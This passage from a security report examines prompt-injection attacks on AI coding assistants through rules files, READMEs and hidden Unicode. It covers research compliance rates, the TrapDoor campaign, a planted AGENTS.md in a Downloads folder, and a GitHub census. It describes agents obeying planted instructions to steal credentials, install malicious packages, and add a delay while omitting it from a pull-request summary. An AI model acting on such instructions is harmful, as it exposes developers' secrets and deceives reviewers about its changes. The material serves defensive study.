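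In a test closer to Pillar's attack, Liu and colleagues changed the instructions so that the assistant would write the malicious commands into a Python file instead of typing them into the terminal. The file contained malicious content in 277 of 314 attempts. Such code would run the next time the developer started the program, so asking permission for each terminal command would not stop it. In a May 2026 article, Liu and colleagues call the weakness a "fundamental architectural flaw" rather than a bug in one application.

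### Whether models follow text that people cannot see

Graves tested the other part of the attack in March 2026, using 30 trivia questions. Each contained a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer, written in either zero-width or tag characters. In some runs, the system prompt (the standing instructions that an application gives a model) included a hint that either mentioned the hidden characters or explained how to decode them. In some runs, the model could also use a tool to run Python code. Graves collected 8,308 answers from five models. The table shows how often each model gave the hidden answer, averaged over both encodings and all levels of hint.

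| Model | Without the Python tool | With the Python tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool helped because a model could write a short program to decode the characters, but it made little difference without a hint. Models followed the hidden text at most 1.1% of the time with neither a tool nor a hint, and 0% to 11% of the time with only the tool.

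When the models had both the tool and a hint, the encoding greatly affected how often they followed the hidden instructions. Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters, but only 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none in tag characters. Graves suspects that the two companies' models split text into tokens differently or were trained on different data. An attacker who did not know which model a developer used could include both encodings.

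A real attacker has less opportunity than a researcher to give a model hints about decoding hidden characters. Someone who controls only a web page cannot write to the system prompt. An attacker who writes a rules file has more access, since Cursor treats rules as system-level instructions, but a visible hint would reveal the attack to anyone who read the file. This suggests that a fully hidden payload would often have failed against these five models.

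That conclusion fits poorly with Embrace The Red's finding that many models follow instructions written in tag characters unaided. The trivia format may explain part of the difference, because each question gave the model an obvious visible task, whereas a rules file normally contains instructions. The format could also have raised compliance rates, since a wrong trivia answer is harmless and models had no safety reason to refuse.

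Multiplying the two studies' rates to combine them would be a mistake. AIShellJack measured how often an assistant acted on a harmful instruction it could read easily, while Graves measured how often a model found and followed a harmless instruction. The models and tasks also differed, and a model that spent a lot of effort decoding a message might be either more or less likely to obey it.

### What newer models change

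Liu and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones resist some attacks much better. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) collected 43 real attacks from GitHub and replayed them against five recent models. Three Claude 5.5 models and GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out the attacker's instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest model, carried it out in eight of the 43 attacks (19%). Small models are a natural choice for an agent that reads every new bug report, so Luna's result may be the most relevant for that job.

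While resisting attacks, Claude Opus 5.5 also failed to do the legitimate task for 22 of the 43 items, because it returned no answer at all. Each model gave only one response per item, and the tools were dummies that recorded requests without acting on them. The results don't transfer directly to rules files, because the attacks came from bug reports and proposed changes, which an agent has good reason to distrust, whereas rules files are supposed to contain instructions.

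Newer models have done worse with instructions that sound like ordinary project advice. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published an attack that used a README, the file that introduces a project to its users. As The Hacker News (2026) describes it, the README recommended running a security-checking script before proposing a change. When a user asked the agent to test the project's security, it ran the script, which started the attacker's program without any warning appearing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* lists Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 among the affected models.

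Better models therefore help most against text that looks like an attack. They help less against a request to run a project's own checks, because a good contributor would follow it.

### TrapDoor

In May 2026 the security company Socket found attackers using rules files in a campaign called TrapDoor. According to The Hacker News (2026), the campaign involved more than 34 malicious packages in over 384 versions, and the earliest activity dated from 22 May. The attackers published the packages on npm, PyPI and Crates.io, the main public collections of packages for JavaScript, Python and Rust. They disguised the packages as tools for cryptocurrency and AI developers, but the code searched for passwords, access keys and digital wallets.

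Several of the npm packages also wrote `.cursorrules` and `CLAUDE.md` files on the victim's machine. These contained hidden instructions for an AI assistant to run a "security scan" that would find the developer's secrets and send them to the attacker. The same packages set up scheduled jobs and used other ordinary methods to stay on the machine, and the attackers evidently saw rules files as another way to do this.

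The attackers also tried to get such files into other people's projects by opening pull requests, one of the routes Karliner had predicted. They targeted popular AI projects, including LangChain, Langflow and Browser Use. Socket thought they were probably testing whether they could introduce AI-related files through the normal process for outside contributions. A maintainer who downloaded the proposed change to test it could have loaded the file before approving it.

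The hidden instructions reportedly used zero-width characters, and GitHub reportedly displayed its hidden-text warning on one of the files. If so, the warning, which GitHub added after Pillar's report, gave at least one reviewer a chance to notice the instructions. Graves's results also suggest that some assistants would not have decoded zero-width text without a hint.

The effect of the rules files is much less clear. The packages were real and contained working code for stealing credentials. But The Hacker News reports no case of a project accepting a pull request or an assistant obeying the hidden instructions, and it does not report how many developers installed the packages. If the malicious package had already run on a machine, the attackers could steal secrets without an assistant's help, so a theft there would not show that the rules file worked.

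Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes another campaign like TrapDoor on a personal blog. It involved a worm called Miasma, whose published toolkit targeted fifteen coding tools. For Cursor, the worm used `.cursorrules` to get the assistant to run a setup script. The script collected credentials and used stolen access tokens to copy the worm into more repositories. Vaughan's post is a weaker source than Socket's research, and it describes what the toolkit could do but does not report how often the Cursor method succeeded.

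### The file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents for businesses, reported a different route on 22 October 2026. Its *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an instructions file, `AGENTS.md`, that the company found in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer, where a coding agent had started work. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, explains that the file looked like routine engineering guidelines, but a section near the end directed the agent to install a malicious npm package called `function-color`. The document's calm tone disguised these instructions, which were in plain sight.

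The agent tried to install the package, so this is better evidence of a working attack than the published account of TrapDoor. Forever says it blocked the installation before any code ran. It could not determine how the file had reached the Downloads folder. The company built a demonstration web page that saves a file there without a click, but nobody knows whether an attacker used that method here. The news site BleepingComputer tried the page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file by default and showed a notification, while Brave asked first. The user would still have to start an agent in the Downloads folder for the attack to work.

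Forever then tested the original file on OpenAI's Codex in an isolated virtual machine. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these runs used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and only one used the real package. David notes that the package belonged to a campaign targeting Windows, although the planted file used a macOS program to start the installation, so it is unclear how much damage the package would have done on the customer's machine.

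For Claude Code, Forever wrote a `CLAUDE.md` file that tried to redirect the assistant's traffic to a server Forever controlled, which leaked a login token in about half of the tests. Forever considered Claude harder to fool, but the two rates come from files with different aims, so they are a poor basis for ranking the products. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) adds that since September 2026 Claude Code has also read `AGENTS.md` when a folder contains no `CLAUDE.md`, so one planted file can now reach both products.

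KIberblick points out that Forever sells the kind of monitoring its report recommends and that nobody has independently checked its figures. The unchecked figures include the test rates and Forever's estimate that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder.

### How common such attacks are on GitHub

The best evidence of how common such attacks are comes from a census by Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware. They searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for text that GitHub hides from readers but an agent receives. They found the 43 attacks they replayed, or about one in every 3.3 million items. Nineteen of the attacks tried to steal an agent's secrets. Twenty-four targeted an agent that the project ran, and nine of those used the names of the agent's real tools or output fields, so whoever wrote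 those nine must have studied the project first.

Most of the hidden text written for AI was not hostile. The researchers found 2,281 examples in issues, pull requests and comments, and two thirds were messages that projects had left for their own agents.

The researchers also examined the READMEs of the two million most popular repositories on GitHub, ranked by stars. They found invisible Unicode in 1,777 of them and decoded every case by hand. Almost all of it was harmless. Only one README contained an invisible instruction to agents reading it. The instruction, written in tag characters, told agents to praise a particular contributor's work and keep the request secret. The researchers did not count this as an attack.

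The census does not establish that invisible instructions are almost nonexistent outside demonstrations, because it did not cover rules files, where Pillar's attack would be. It checked for invisible Unicode only in READMEs. In issues, pull requests and comments, it checked only for HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that a browser does not display. It also covered the descriptions of pull requests but not the files they would change, so it could not have found the rules files that TrapDoor's attackers proposed.

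All 43 attacks in the census used HTML comments, which are an easier way to hide text in many places because they need no special characters and are so common that they attract little attention. But anyone who opened a rules file in a text editor would see an HTML comment in it. Invisible characters may therefore be more useful in a rules file than in an issue, which people normally read on GitHub's website, where HTML comments aren't displayed.

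### Text that outlives the package

Software supply chain security has mostly dealt with code. Companies list the packages they use, scan them for known malware and remove malicious ones. A README or rules file looks like documentation and may contain no code, but an agent that follows it can run commands or write software. A scanner that searches for malicious programs may miss harmful instructions written in plain English.

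Scanners can miss settings files too. Google Cloud describes a malicious `tasks.json` file, in a Cursor folder inside a supposed coding test, that was designed to make a developer's machine download and run an attacker's program. Security engines on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners, missed it for several days. An AI tool described what the file would do and flagged the risk, and a human analyst confirmed that the file was malicious. A rules file can be written to get the same result using ordinary language instead of settings that a program carries out.

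Deleting a malicious package leaves behind any rules file it has written, and the remaining danger depends on that file's instructions. The npm registry has replaced `function-color` with a harmless placeholder, so an old `AGENTS.md` that tells an agent to install it should no longer deliver the malware. TrapDoor's fake security scan is harder to stop this way, because the assistant could search for secrets without downloading anything. If a developer added the rules file to a shared repository, colleagues who never installed the package would also receive it.

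Deleting the rules file may not be enough either. The file in Forever's case contained instructions for Codex to change its settings for the whole computer, which would have affected later sessions in any folder. A thorough clean-up therefore has to cover the package, the rules file, the assistant's settings and any code the assistant wrote while the file was present.

NVIDIA showed that a compromised software library could detect that it was running inside Codex and write an `AGENTS.md` file with instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and omit the change from its pull request summary. OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library. This is a reasonable point about access, since a compromised library that can write a rules file can probably alter the program directly.

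The agent still makes the attacker's change harder to notice, because it mixes the change with edits the developer asked for and omits it from the summary. A change made directly by a library may stand out as unexplained. The pull request can then spread the altered code to people who never used the library. OpenAI's argument also does not cover the Downloads case or TrapDoor's pull requests, in which the text file could arrive without a malicious package running first.

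Teams can apply some of their existing controls to rules files, such as requiring a named person to approve changes. Most of the `.cursorrules` files in the Leiden University study never changed, so an alert for every edit would produce few false alarms in most projects. The alert would be especially useful when an installation script made the edit, because developers don't expect installing a package to rewrite their coding assistant's instructions.
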